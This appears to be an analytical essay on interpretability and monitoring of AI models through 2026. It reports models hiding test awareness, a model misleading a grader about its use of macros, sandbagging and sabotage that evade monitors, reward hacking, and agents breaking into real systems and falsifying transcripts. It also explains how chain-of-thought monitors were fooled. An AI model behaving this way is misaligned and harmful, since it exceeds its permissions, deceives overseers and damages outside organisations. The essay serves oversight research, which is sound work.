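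The audit of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 had better controls. Anthropic dropped the SAE features and used only vectors made from contrasting prompts. For comparison, it made vectors in the same way from neutral pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. Only the vector contrasting testing with conversation had a clear effect. It moderately increased harmful behaviour in the automated audits, mainly by making the model more willing to help with misuse. Rates of harmful behaviour in the sabotage, framing and blackmail scenarios stayed near zero.

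A result near zero is reassuring only if steering has stopped the model from recognising the test. Anthropic checked this on the blackmail scenarios with an activation oracle. Steering substantially reduced unspoken recognition, but the rate remained fairly high. The absolute rate is hard to interpret, because Anthropic counted a transcript as showing awareness if the oracle's reading of any one of 50 tokens suggested it. If each reading independently had a 2 per cent chance of a false alarm, 64 per cent of transcripts in which the model suspected nothing would be counted as showing awareness. Still, the scenarios did not show how the model would behave if it fully believed they were real.

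Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, took the harsher view that steering mostly hides the model's awareness. Anthropic's measurements don't quite support this, since unspoken recognition also fell. Anthropic raised a different difficulty: the model may recognise misuse partly by asking whether a request is a test, which it would then also do with real users. If so, subtracting the vector removes a safeguard that works in real use, and the steered model looks worse than the one customers get. Zvi thought this should not be hard to test. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 and recommended a deeper investigation of evaluation awareness.

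The effect had been shrinking, but suppressing the recognition in Claude Opus 4.7 reportedly increased deceptive behaviour more than it had in any earlier Claude model. Anthropic called this moderately concerning but released the model. Steering may also work less well in other models. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) found that steering alone failed in models with fewer than 14 billion parameters, while rewriting the prompts to look less like tests worked less well on larger models. The researchers called a combination of the two "moderately efficient".

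Evaluation awareness has persisted in later models. In June 2026, Anthropic said that its rate was significant in Claude Mythos 5, as it had been in Claude Opus 4.8, and that the models did not always put it into words. *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card*, a critique posted on LessWrong that month, argued that Anthropic was still underestimating the problem.

Anthropic had warned in 2025 that even a perfect understanding of how a model behaves in contrived tests would probably not be enough, and that developers also need realistic tests. Realistic tests take a lot of work to make, and DeepMind notes that Sonnet 4.5 could detect text written by a language model, which rules out most of the easier ways of making them.

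## Reading a model's written reasoning, and the tools meant to replace it

Anthropic could see that Claude Sonnet 4.5 suspected it was being tested because the model often wrote its suspicions down. From late 2024, AI companies released reasoning models, which they train to work through a problem in writing, often at length, before answering. The companies wanted better answers, but the text also made a simple safety check possible. A second language model, called a monitor, can read the reasoning and flag any plan to cheat or mislead. Setting up a monitor takes little more than a prompt and some computing power. It requires no features, probes or steering vectors, and uses almost none of the research on model internals done since 2014.

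### Why hard problems end up in the text

A language model writes one token at a time. For each token, the activations usually pass once through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps of a calculation can build on one another. The model can exceed this limit by writing down intermediate results, because it takes its earlier tokens as input and can use those results from the first layer onwards.

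One test question asks for the motto of the US state whose position in the order of joining the union is the atomic number of cadmium. The model has to recall that the number is 48, that the 48th state was Arizona, and that Arizona's motto is "Ditat Deus". To do this in a single pass, it must find each fact in a later layer than the previous fact, because activations only move forward. If each fact sat in one layer chosen at random, three facts would be in the right order one time in six (1/3!), and five facts one time in 120. Real models may store a fact in several places, which improves the odds, but Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, found that Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 did little better than chance on three-step questions like this without written reasoning.

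Tomek Korbak and a large group of co-authors from AI companies, universities and safety organisations built on this point in a 2025 position paper on chain-of-thought monitorability, or how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning. They argued that on hard enough tasks a model has to use the text as working memory, so a difficult plan to cause harm should leave traces there. On easier tasks, a model may write out its reasoning without needing to. They expected monitors to miss some misbehaviour, and they warned that the ability to monitor reasoning was fragile. Developers could lose it by training models not to write suspicious-looking reasoning, by rewarding only final answers until the text drifted away from ordinary language, or by adopting designs that reason in activations instead of words. Redwood Research cites the paper to support its view that the chain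 of thought is valuable for overseeing models.

There was already evidence that the text could mislead. In March 2025, Fortune (2025) reported two findings from Anthropic's circuit research. On a question easy enough to answer at once, Claude claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it in the model's internals. This fits the working-memory account, since the model did not need the text. The other finding fits less well, because Claude misrepresented its reasoning to please the user when the researchers gave it a hard maths problem with an incorrect hint. Difficulty therefore doesn't guarantee an honest explanation. The first finding also depended on interpretability, because the text alone could not have shown that the calculation was missing.

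In its research on monitorability, OpenAI scored a monitor by multiplying the share of bad runs it flags by the share of good runs it leaves alone. A monitor that flags 80 per cent of bad runs and clears 90 per cent of good ones scores 0.72, while one that flags half of all runs at random scores 0.25. OpenAI found that scores tended to rise with the length of the reasoning, as one would expect if longer reasoning shows more of the model's work.

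### The decline in 2026

A model that can control its written reasoning could keep incriminating thoughts out of it. Korbak, Carroll and Baker therefore proposed an early-warning test for OpenAI that measures "controllability", or how often a model obeys instructions about what its chain of thought should look like. No frontier model they tested scored above 15.4 per cent. Models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. The researchers concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time. OpenAI began to report it for each new frontier model, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking.

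The warning came in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra. Forkast, a news site, gives its controllability as 60.9 per cent, up from 16.1 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. Astra scored significantly lower than Sol at most output lengths, so writing less can't fully explain the decline.

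OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. When OpenAI pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could underperform on tests without being detected and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks that the company's internal monitors missed. OpenAI found no evidence of messages hidden in innocent-looking text, which it took as a sign that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

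OpenAI considers Astra better aligned than Sol. One piece of evidence is a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. But the number of flags depends on both how often the model misbehaves and how often the monitor catches it. If two models each misbehave in 100 tasks, and the monitor catches 60 per cent of cases with one and 30 per cent with the other, the second gets half as many flags without behaving better. OpenAI also reports better results on other alignment tests, so at least some of the improvement is probably real, but it acknowledges in the system card that evaluation awareness limits what those tests can show.

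Anthropic's models have moved in a similar direction. Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as among the most capable models it had tested at controlling the contents of its written reasoning. Zvi reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, had even stronger covert abilities, though Anthropic did not think they were strong enough to undermine its case that the risk was low. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that, more often than any other recent Claude model, it expressed suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic said made its behaviour in real use harder to predict. So the written reasoning still contains useful information, though Anthropic found with Mythos 5 that a model may leave out some of its suspicions.

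Models are also getting better at reasoning without writing. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures how long a wrong-or-right question would take a person if models answer such questions correctly half the time when they must reply immediately. For GPT-5.5 the figure was roughly three minutes, and it had doubled about once a year since 2019. The researchers stress that this measures what a model could do unseen, not what it does. They also attribute most of the gains since GPT-4 to written reasoning, which is encouraging for monitoring because the most capable behaviour still depends on the text.

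At that rate, models would take a little over four years to go from three-minute questions to hour-long ones. But a monitor has to catch the step where the model decides to do something wrong, and that step may be easy for the model even if the whole task is hard. Planning a long act of sabotage probably takes written reasoning, but deciding to give a wrong answer on a test could fit well within three minutes. So OpenAI's finding that evasion is mostly limited to easy tasks is only partly reassuring.

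The trend could also break. Astra does much better than Sol on multi-step questions when neither can reason in writing, though it still fails some of them. Forkast attributes the less readable reasoning to recurrent depth, in which a model runs its activations through some of the same layers repeatedly before it writes anything. For example, 20 layers run five times would allow as many sequential steps as 100 ordinary layers. Being able to take more steps without writing would weaken the main reason for writing them down. Redwood Research has proposed that companies disclose how much of this unseen reasoning their designs allow. It has suggested a measure based on Google DeepMind's concept of opaque serial depth, the amount of sequential thinking a model can do without putting it into words.

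### Translating activations into sentences

If the text becomes less informative, developers will want to read the activations directly. The closest thing to a replacement chain of thought is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced in May. An NLA consists of two language models, both made from copies of the model under study:

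1. The verbalizer takes a list of activations *h* from one layer and writes a description *z* of up to about 500 tokens.
2. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to recover the original activations. Its attempt is *R(z)*.

Training reduces the average squared error, ‖*h* − *R(z)*‖². The reconstructor learns from the difference between its output and the real activations. The verbalizer learns by trial and error, and it gets a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a closer match. Anthropic explains that this method works without known correct descriptions, which aren't available because nobody knows what an activation really encodes.

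The researchers report quality as the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the NLA's error to the error from guessing the average activation every time. If guessing the average gives an error of 1.0 and the NLA gives 0.3, the score is 0.7. Their finished NLAs scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so even the best left about a fifth of the variance unexplained.

The two models could score well without producing text that makes sense, by developing a private code, and some early runs did produce garbled text while the score rose. To prevent this, the team first trained the verbalizer on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, then penalised it for drifting too far from its starting point. When the researchers paraphrased the finished descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French, the scores fell only slightly, which is good evidence against a code. For the starting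 summaries, the team had asked Opus to imagine what a language model must be "thinking about" as it read a passage. Dubach (2026) points out in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* that the NLA's inner-monologue style comes partly from this exercise. A description that sounds like a model's private thoughts may therefore seem more authentic than it is.

### Invented details

NLA descriptions also contain made-up claims. One description of a passage about Korean historical records included a specific source that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were more often right than claims about names or quotations, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. They advise reading the descriptions for themes and giving little weight to any single detail.

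Reconstruction only partly filters out such errors. Deleting a true claim from a description usually damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to judge individual claims. False claims related to the passage also mattered more than unrelated ones, presumably because the name of the wrong Korean king still points the reconstructor towards Korean history. The share of false claims stayed about the same throughout training even though the reconstructions improved, so a better reconstruction score does not mean a more truthful description.

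These checks also cover only claims about the text, which anyone can compare with the original. A claim that the model suspects a test or wants to mislead a grader can't be checked this way, so the team had to look for indirect evidence, which it found in several cases.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian well before the answer began, and even before the user mentioned vodka, which suggested that the model represented the user as a non-native English speaker from early on. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples with translated questions and untranslated answers, which they then found in the training data. It would have been hard to reach this hypothesis with a probe, because nobody would have thought to train one for it.

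A case from the training of Claude Mythos Preview is closer to what a chain-of-thought monitor should catch. The model had to complete a task without using macros (stored sequences of commands). It used one anyway and added a label saying it had not. The model didn't explain this in its written output, but the NLA's descriptions referred to misleading a grader. An attentive reader of the code might also have caught this, because the label is suspicious by itself.

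The researchers also tested whether a description captured something the model used. While Opus 4.6 was writing a rhyming couplet about a rabbit, they edited the NLA's description to refer to a mouse. They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and used the difference between the results as a steering vector. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. The rest of the time, the description may have been right about the plan but wrong about where or how the model stored it.

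### Can an NLA find what the text leaves out?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so, using 16 evaluations and samples of real use. As in the blackmail check with an activation oracle, they counted a transcript as showing awareness if any of 50 tokens, here chosen at random, gave a sign of it. They found awareness in more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of the evaluations. On seven of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in writing.

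False alarms were rare. The NLA flagged only 2 of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal coding work, both conversations about designing evaluations. The measure also rose when the team steered the model towards believing it was in a test, fell when they steered it away, and mostly fell when they rewrote the prompts to look more realistic. This is good evidence that NLAs respond to the model's belief that it is being tested, though the percentages do not measure how strong that belief is.

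In the blackmail scenario, reading the model's text turned up mentions of a test more often than the NLA, the proposed replacement, detected awareness of one. The 50-token sample could easily miss a brief remark in a response of several thousand tokens, but the NLA's descriptions of tokens right next to the remark showed no sign of awareness either.

In an auditing test, an AI agent investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose hidden aim was to exploit the biases of reward models, the same aim as in Anthropic's 2025 auditing game. Noqta reports that agents with an NLA identified the aim in 12 to 15 per cent of runs, compared with under 3 per cent without one, and Dubach gives the same range. SAEs did not help the agents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues emphasise that the agents could succeed without access to the model's training data, which earlier tools had not reliably made possible.

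That is a large relative improvement, but the agents still failed in at least 85 per cent of runs, and the conditions favoured the NLA in two ways. The researchers built it from the altered model, which had been trained on the invented documents about reward models, so the verbalizer could draw on what it learned from them as well as on the activations. They consider this realistic, since a company would also build an NLA from its own model. They also knew from earlier research which layer to examine. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the motive behind them, and someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose.

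NLAs did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the agents found either. They mainly helped the agents connect a behaviour to its cause. When agents could search only the first part of the training data, which contained the incriminating documents, a simple search usually found them, and the NLA added nothing. Later tests by Karvonen and colleagues are a further reason for caution, because NLAs did not improve predictions about natural behaviour.

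The other obstacle is the amount of computation NLAs need. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript produces about 5 million tokens, whereas a monitor reads the 10,000 once. The researchers consider around 10,000 tokens the practical limit, and describing every token throughout a training run isn't feasible. NLAs are therefore better suited to investigating a suspicious passage than to watching everything a model does. Training an NLA for a model with 27 billion parameters took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, and could be prohibitive for the largest models. However, an NLA trained on an early version of a model seems to work on later versions, so developers may not have to train a new one for each version.

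### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic's Jacobian lens, or J-lens, introduced in July 2026, takes much less compute to run. It translates the activations at an intermediate layer into words by multiplying them by a fixed table of numbers. A Jacobian is a table that records how much each later number in a calculation would change if each earlier number were altered slightly. Researchers compute these tables at many positions in text and average them to get one table per layer. If a model is working out the motto question, researchers hope that an intermediate layer will yield "Arizona" even though the model never writes it.

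Averaging is also the method's main weakness. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that some positions give very noisy sensitivities, which corrupt the average. In an invented example, strengthening an activation raises the score for "Arizona" by 2 at each of three positions but lowers it by 14 at a noisy fourth. The average is (2 + 2 + 2 − 14) / 4 = −2, so a sign that the model is thinking of Arizona would count as evidence against it. The lens can also produce words that have nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

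Ayonrinde and Lindsey's improved version, the J++ lens, sorts the activations at each layer into groups and computes a separate table for each group. It then combines the tables using learned weights, which in practice mostly discard the groups that give poor readings. In the example, dropping the noisy position restores the average to 2. It also filters out spurious words and uses a better method of computing sensitivities, taken from another variant, the R-lens. The J++ lens recovered the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens. Anthropic asks readers to treat the results like preliminary findings that a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

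The result is still one table per layer, so each reading with the lens takes a single multiplication, and developers could apply it far more widely than an NLA. But it gives a list of words rather than an explanation. "Grader" and "mislead" might both appear because the model plans to mislead its grader or because it has been asked to write about exam fraud. A written chain of thought would usually make clear which. Because the lens relies on simple multiplication, it may also miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form. An NLA might read such information, though its verbalizer can produce an interpretation that the activations do not support. Developers could sensibly run the lens on everything and use an NLA to investigate what it flags, but the studies so far do not test this.

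### What the case means for an early start

Critics who expect early work to miss its target have a strong case here. In 2023 and early 2024, much of the field's effort went into SAEs. Soon afterwards, reading a model's written reasoning became a useful check because companies changed how they trained models to perform better, which interpretability researchers could hardly have prepared for.

The candidate replacements also draw less on the early research than one might expect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the verbalizer as fundamentally a black box, and they trained it with methods that AI companies already used on language models, without anyone having to solve superposition first. But they relied on older interpretability tools, including steering vectors and circuits built from SAE features, to check the results. Without these tools, it would have been much harder to distinguish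 real findings from plausible but false explanations.

The decline of written reasoning still makes the lead-time argument more urgent. A replacement has to work by the time the text stops being informative, which could be well before the most dangerous systems arrive. After testing Astra, OpenAI stressed the importance of auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought. Two researchers first proposed something like an NLA in 2023, and Anthropic used one to audit a commercial model about three years later, in early 2026. The tool still invents details and needs a person or another method to check it. The J-lens improved within three months, but only in its readings on tests of known reasoning steps.

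Developers may be able to gain time by keeping written reasoning informative for longer. OpenAI has committed not to train its frontier reasoning models directly on the content of their chains of thought, and companies could avoid designs that move more of the reasoning out of the written text. Either choice could put a company at a disadvantage if rivals get better performance by doing the opposite.

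The replacements are also worth testing now, even if they are not needed yet, because written reasoning is one of the few things researchers can check them against. In the blackmail scenario, researchers could tell that the NLA had missed the model's suspicion because the model had stated it openly. If future models don't write such thoughts down, an NLA that misses them will look the same as one that correctly finds nothing.

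## Unauthorised actions by AI agents in 2026, and what the tools could explain

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a cybersecurity test found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during similar tests, because a mistake in an outside company's test environment had left the models connected to the internet. It later found a fourth case, from January. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had also taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had given the model internet access on purpose. The Claude models and at least one of the OpenAI models were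 running without the safeguards that normally block hacking.

Nobody had planted this behaviour, and it affected real companies. Investigators wanted to know what the models had thought they were doing, and inspecting the models' internals might help to answer that.

### Did Claude believe it was in a simulation?

Anthropic's four cases were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve secret information. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access. In the case that worries Anthropic most, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to get into a security company's database. In its chain of thought, the model repeatedly described the internet it was using as simulated.

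In July, Anthropic largely accepted such statements and called the incidents closer to operational failures. In a longer assessment in September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. It left the British incident for a separate assessment.

Most of the September evidence comes from the transcripts and from experiments that edit them. The researchers showed each result of Mythos 5's commands to a fresh copy of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79 per cent of these results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said that a result was such a sign only three times, or for about 1 per cent of its actions. The model could therefore recognise the evidence but mostly read it differently in context.

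The researchers also replayed parts of the run with altered evidence. Adding signs of a real network just before the model committed to its plan raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent. But the rate at which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45 per cent. Only a line explicitly stating that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. A reminder of which systems it was allowed to touch stopped it in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder came last, but in only 40 per cent when it came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model kept going partly because it had already started.

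The same methods worked on two of the other cases:

- An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly decided that it was a replica. It later recognised a real company's name and stopped, but did so in only 5.5 per cent of replays from that point. When the researchers offered it a way to give up without penalty, it always took it within four turns of losing its original target.
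- Claude Opus 4.7 knew that it was attacking a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It acted against the company's system in about 69 per cent of unmodified replays. This fell to 23 per cent when a notice said that access was not permitted, and to zero when the instructions prohibited it.

Anthropic reports no white-box results for Opus 4.7, and had made only a preliminary assessment of the January incident.

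These experiments give good evidence of what would have stopped each model, but they can't establish whether Mythos 5 internally represented the internet as real without saying so. Karvonen and colleagues had worried about this kind of question, which editing a prompt can't settle.

### What the activations added

Anthropic looked for hidden doubts with natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe activations in sentences, and with the template lens, which scores how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word in a collection of texts. The template lens is a different tool from the Jacobian lens.

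In sentences where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the template lens picked up words of uncertainty, such as "probably" and "perhaps", at 11.6 per cent of positions, although the model wrote nothing hesitant. In matched control sentences the figure was 8.2 per cent. The difference is small. If a position were equally likely to come from either group, picking up an uncertainty word there would raise the probability that it came from a sentence calling the environment simulated from 50 per cent to only about 59 per cent, or 11.6 / (11.6 + 8.2).

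The NLA result is more striking. In 234 of its actions, Mythos 5 explicitly referred to the environment as simulated, and for 44 of them (19 per cent) the NLA's descriptions indicated that the environment was real. The researchers excluded cases where the surrounding text raised that possibility, since the NLA might have been repeating the text. But Anthropic gives no control figure for this result, so it is hard to know how many of the 44 were false alarms. "Real" is also ambiguous. In one description, a real Stripe checkout page had loaded, which could mean that the model privately believed it was on the public internet, or only that the page looked the way a payment page should.

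The researchers also used NLAs on the models' answers to follow-up questions. In 103 of the 2,430 answers where Mythos 5 called its actions harmless (4 per cent), they found a stable sign of rationalisation, such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that this may not indicate rationalisation, because the model was in fact writing an argument that its situation was simulated, and the NLA may just have described that argument.

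In 225 of 300 answers, the internal research model said it would not attack a target it knew was real, but in 210 of these it continued the task anyway. Ten of the 210 showed signs of rationalisation. For comparison, Anthropic looked at answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped, and found no reliable sign of rationalisation. If that group consisted only of the remaining 15 answers, the comparison is weak evidence, because 15 answers would contain no signs about half the time even if signs were equally common in both groups (0.952¹⁵ ≈ 0.48).

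The NLA also suggested rationalisation at one moment in the research model's original run, after the model had established that its internet access was real and was finding reasons to carry on. Otherwise, the white-box tools showed no sign that the model was leaving doubts out of its chain of thought.

Anthropic called the white-box results on Mythos 5 inconclusive on their own. It said it trusts the written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. But the white-box results agree with some of the other evidence. For example, Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27 per cent of answers when told its reply was private, compared with 13 per cent otherwise. So about four months after Anthropic published the NLA, researchers could use the tools but couldn't yet rely on them.

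### OpenAI's agents, studied from transcripts

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, investigated the Hugging Face attack for METR and Redwood Research. They asked how the agents reasoned and worked together, and whether they tried to conceal what they did. Their main sources were more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts with the original chains of thought.

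The investigators describe no work on the models' internals. They could not have done any on the main model, an internal OpenAI model that accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack. OpenAI told them that its own researchers had no access either. White-box methods need the model as well as a record of what it wrote, so a company that locks a model away for security also prevents this kind of investigation. The investigators also could not replay the main model from edited transcripts, which Anthropic had done with its own models.

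The transcripts still revealed a good deal about the agents' motives. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which they had to attack a program through one specified weakness. The test's creators estimate that about 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be attacked in this way, and the agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. Within hours, agents had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any task. But they had read the paper describing the test, and believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. They spent days trying to fool this scorer, although OpenAI was not using one and they could have submitted the answers.

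OpenAI first reported that its agents broke into Hugging Face to steal solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. After reading what the agents had written, Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the attack seemed to be driven mainly by a wish to understand how the scorer worked. Many agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution to steal.

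The investigation also depended on AI to read the transcripts. Many ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits. About 5 per cent of the agents under investigation ran on the same model. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them.

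In the LessWrong comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, one reader asked whether interpretability could help when the transcripts were close to impossible to read. Running an NLA on all of them would have taken too much computation because they were so long. A probe that needs little computation might have helped investigators choose which passages to read, but they would first have needed access to the model. Another commenter asked about using openly available models to read the transcripts, because researchers could then inspect those models' internals.

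### A different danger from the expected one

People who make the lead-time argument usually have in mind a model that hides long-term goals and behaves well until it can act on them. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercises, no coordination between models and no attempts to evade oversight. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in the January case tried to abandon its task eight times, but a fault in the test prevented it from doing so.

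OpenAI's agents came closer to the expected danger. They coordinated on a large scale, and at least 20 per cent of those in the dataset showed a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts. About 7 per cent falsified some entries, although the cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests. But the agents discussed all this openly in their chains of thought. Greenblatt (2026) adds, in a summary of the same title, that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

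This is evidence that tools built to detect one kind of danger can be poorly suited to the dangers that actually arise. A detector for secret long-term goals would have found little. A lie detector might also have missed Mythos 5's actions, because Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have been more careful when it recognised a test, whereas Mythos 5 used its belief that it was in a simulation to justify doing harm. Researchers could study both with the same steering vector for evaluation awareness, but subtracting it might have made Mythos 5 behave better, not worse. Anthropic doesn't list steering among its methods for the assessment. The internal research model did behave better when researchers changed the text. It stopped every time they began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real.

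General-purpose tools were a better fit. Researchers had not designed NLAs to study rationalisation, but could use them for that when the question came up. Anthropic also had a relevant model organism, a version of Claude Opus 4.8 trained to exploit flaws in how its work was scored (reward hacking). In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, that version attacked in 38 per cent of runs, while none of the eight production models tested did so. The result suggests that reward hacking during training may contribute to such attacks, though the simulation did not reproduce hundreds of agents working together.

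The incidents are much weaker evidence about more capable systems. Anthropic found its cases by searching transcripts for signs of internet access, and later extended the search to about 481 million transcripts. This is a good way to find break-ins, but it would miss a model that behaved well while waiting for an opportunity. METR's agreement with OpenAI also excluded the question of whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. A post on X archived by The Code warns that these agents communicated and reasoned in natural language, while future ones may do most or all of their reasoning in activations. If so, investigators could no longer establish a motive from the transcripts.

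### Explaining an attack and stopping one

Anthropic applied its white-box tools after the attacks were over, when an explanation can take weeks and still be useful. To stop an attack, a tool has to run while the model is working, cost little enough to use all the time, and give a clear enough signal to justify blocking an action. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening, so it had no suspicious transcript to investigate at the time.

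Anthropic tested several of its safeguards on the recorded incidents. The table gives the share of turns or actions each safeguard would have flagged or blocked.

| Safeguard | Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters against hacking | over 40% | over 40% | over 40% |
| Check on each action, used in Claude Code | 66% | 7% | 55% |
| Monitor that reads transcripts afterwards | about 1% | incident flagged, no rate given | about 50% |

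The filters would have ended every session, since a single flagged turn is enough. But because the models had been assigned to hack, the filters also flagged many turns before the models reached the internet, which is why testers switch them off. Anthropic refers to "probe classifier scores" for these filters without explaining the term. If the scores come from probes on activations, the white-box method most likely to have been able to stop the attacks is also the simplest. Anthropic says its newer monitors, built to block escapes from test environments, catch these behaviours reliably.

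The third row shows a weakness in monitoring a model's chain of thought. The monitor accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that the environment was simulated and the activity therefore allowed. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about 50 per cent of actions instead of 1 per cent. A model that has reasoned its way into a mistake can therefore mislead a monitor without hiding a plan. An NLA might help, because it sometimes described the environment as real when the text called it simulated. Anthropic does not report testing the NLA as an alarm. If it flagged a fifth of such passages, it would be useful only if its false-alarm rate were much lower than that.

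Ordinary security would have done more than interpretability tools. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. OpenAI also had an early warning that required no knowledge of the models' internals. On 4 July, its agents caused an outage in the internal software store they were using to exchange messages. OpenAI paused some tests, worked on the security hole it had found and switched to a new copy of the store, which erased the messages. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and agents were exchanging messages again the next day. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* maintains that the safeguards on the company's public products would have detected the attack as unsafe.

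Explaining one incident can help to prevent the next, but here too the useful evidence came mostly from outside the models. Anthropic's checks before release had not led it to expect misbehaviour this severe. To look for causes in training, it compared Mythos 5 with a version trained on more exercises designed to teach appropriate limits. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, that version averaged about 2.8 and the released Mythos 5 about 4.1. Anthropic concluded that leaving out some of these exercises had probably been a mistake, though it found no single root cause.

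In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. Whenever the newer models took such an action, their output had already described the environment as fake, which it was. The results therefore do not show how these models would act on a network they believed was real, and Anthropic's white-box tools cannot yet reliably determine whether a model believes its own statements about its environment.

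## Two laboratories turn to nearer-term work, and the case for long bets

Two of the best-known interpretability teams no longer treat a complete understanding of neural networks as their main goal. Eight members of Google DeepMind's team announced their change of strategy on 1 December 2025, and *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic on 3 December 2026. Both teams moved from ambitious interpretability towards pragmatic interpretability, which means choosing and judging work on a model's internals by its results on concrete safety tasks. Because these teams had started early, their reasons for changing course are some of the best available evidence on whether starting early was worthwhile.

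### The case against starting before the danger appears

A researcher who wants to detect a danger that does not exist yet has to guess what form it will take. No experiment can show whether the guess is right, so the researcher ends up choosing between tools by their elegance or by whatever is easy to measure. The real danger will probably differ from the guess, and someone who starts once it has arrived can test an idea in days. That person may need only months to build a better tool than the one the early researcher spent years on.

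To illustrate how much testing matters, suppose each idea for a detector has a one-in-five chance of working, independently of the others. A team that can test twelve ideas has about a 93 per cent chance (1 − 0.8¹²) of finding at least one that works. A team that can't test its ideas has to pick one, so its chance stays at 20 per cent however many ideas it has.

Google DeepMind's team wants its work to be useful within about ten years. It thinks AGI could well arrive within two to five years, and particularly values work that would be useful by then. It most wants to influence futures where AGI arrives that soon, and today's models are better stand-ins for the dangerous systems in those futures than for systems built later. The team also believes that long-term progress usually breaks down into shorter steps, and that research with feedback makes more progress for the same effort than research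 without it. It would still believe this if AGI were 20 years away.

The team's advice depends mostly on its belief about feedback. Amodei expected his "MRI for AI" by 2035 at the latest, and ten years from December 2025 is the end of 2035, so a ten-year limit alone would not rule it out. A two-to-five-year limit might, but only for people who share that forecast. If the team is right about feedback, its advice applies whatever the date.

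The team was also disappointed by the results of ambitious work, including its own. Most existing techniques work poorly on the behaviour that now matters, that of large models acting as agents in complicated settings and writing long chains of thought. A model chooses each token it writes partly at random, which breaks the standard methods for tracing a calculation from one step to the next. When researchers disable one component of a network, others may compensate, so the experiment understates what the component was doing. SAEs still leave out a significant part of the activations, with no sign that the gap will close.

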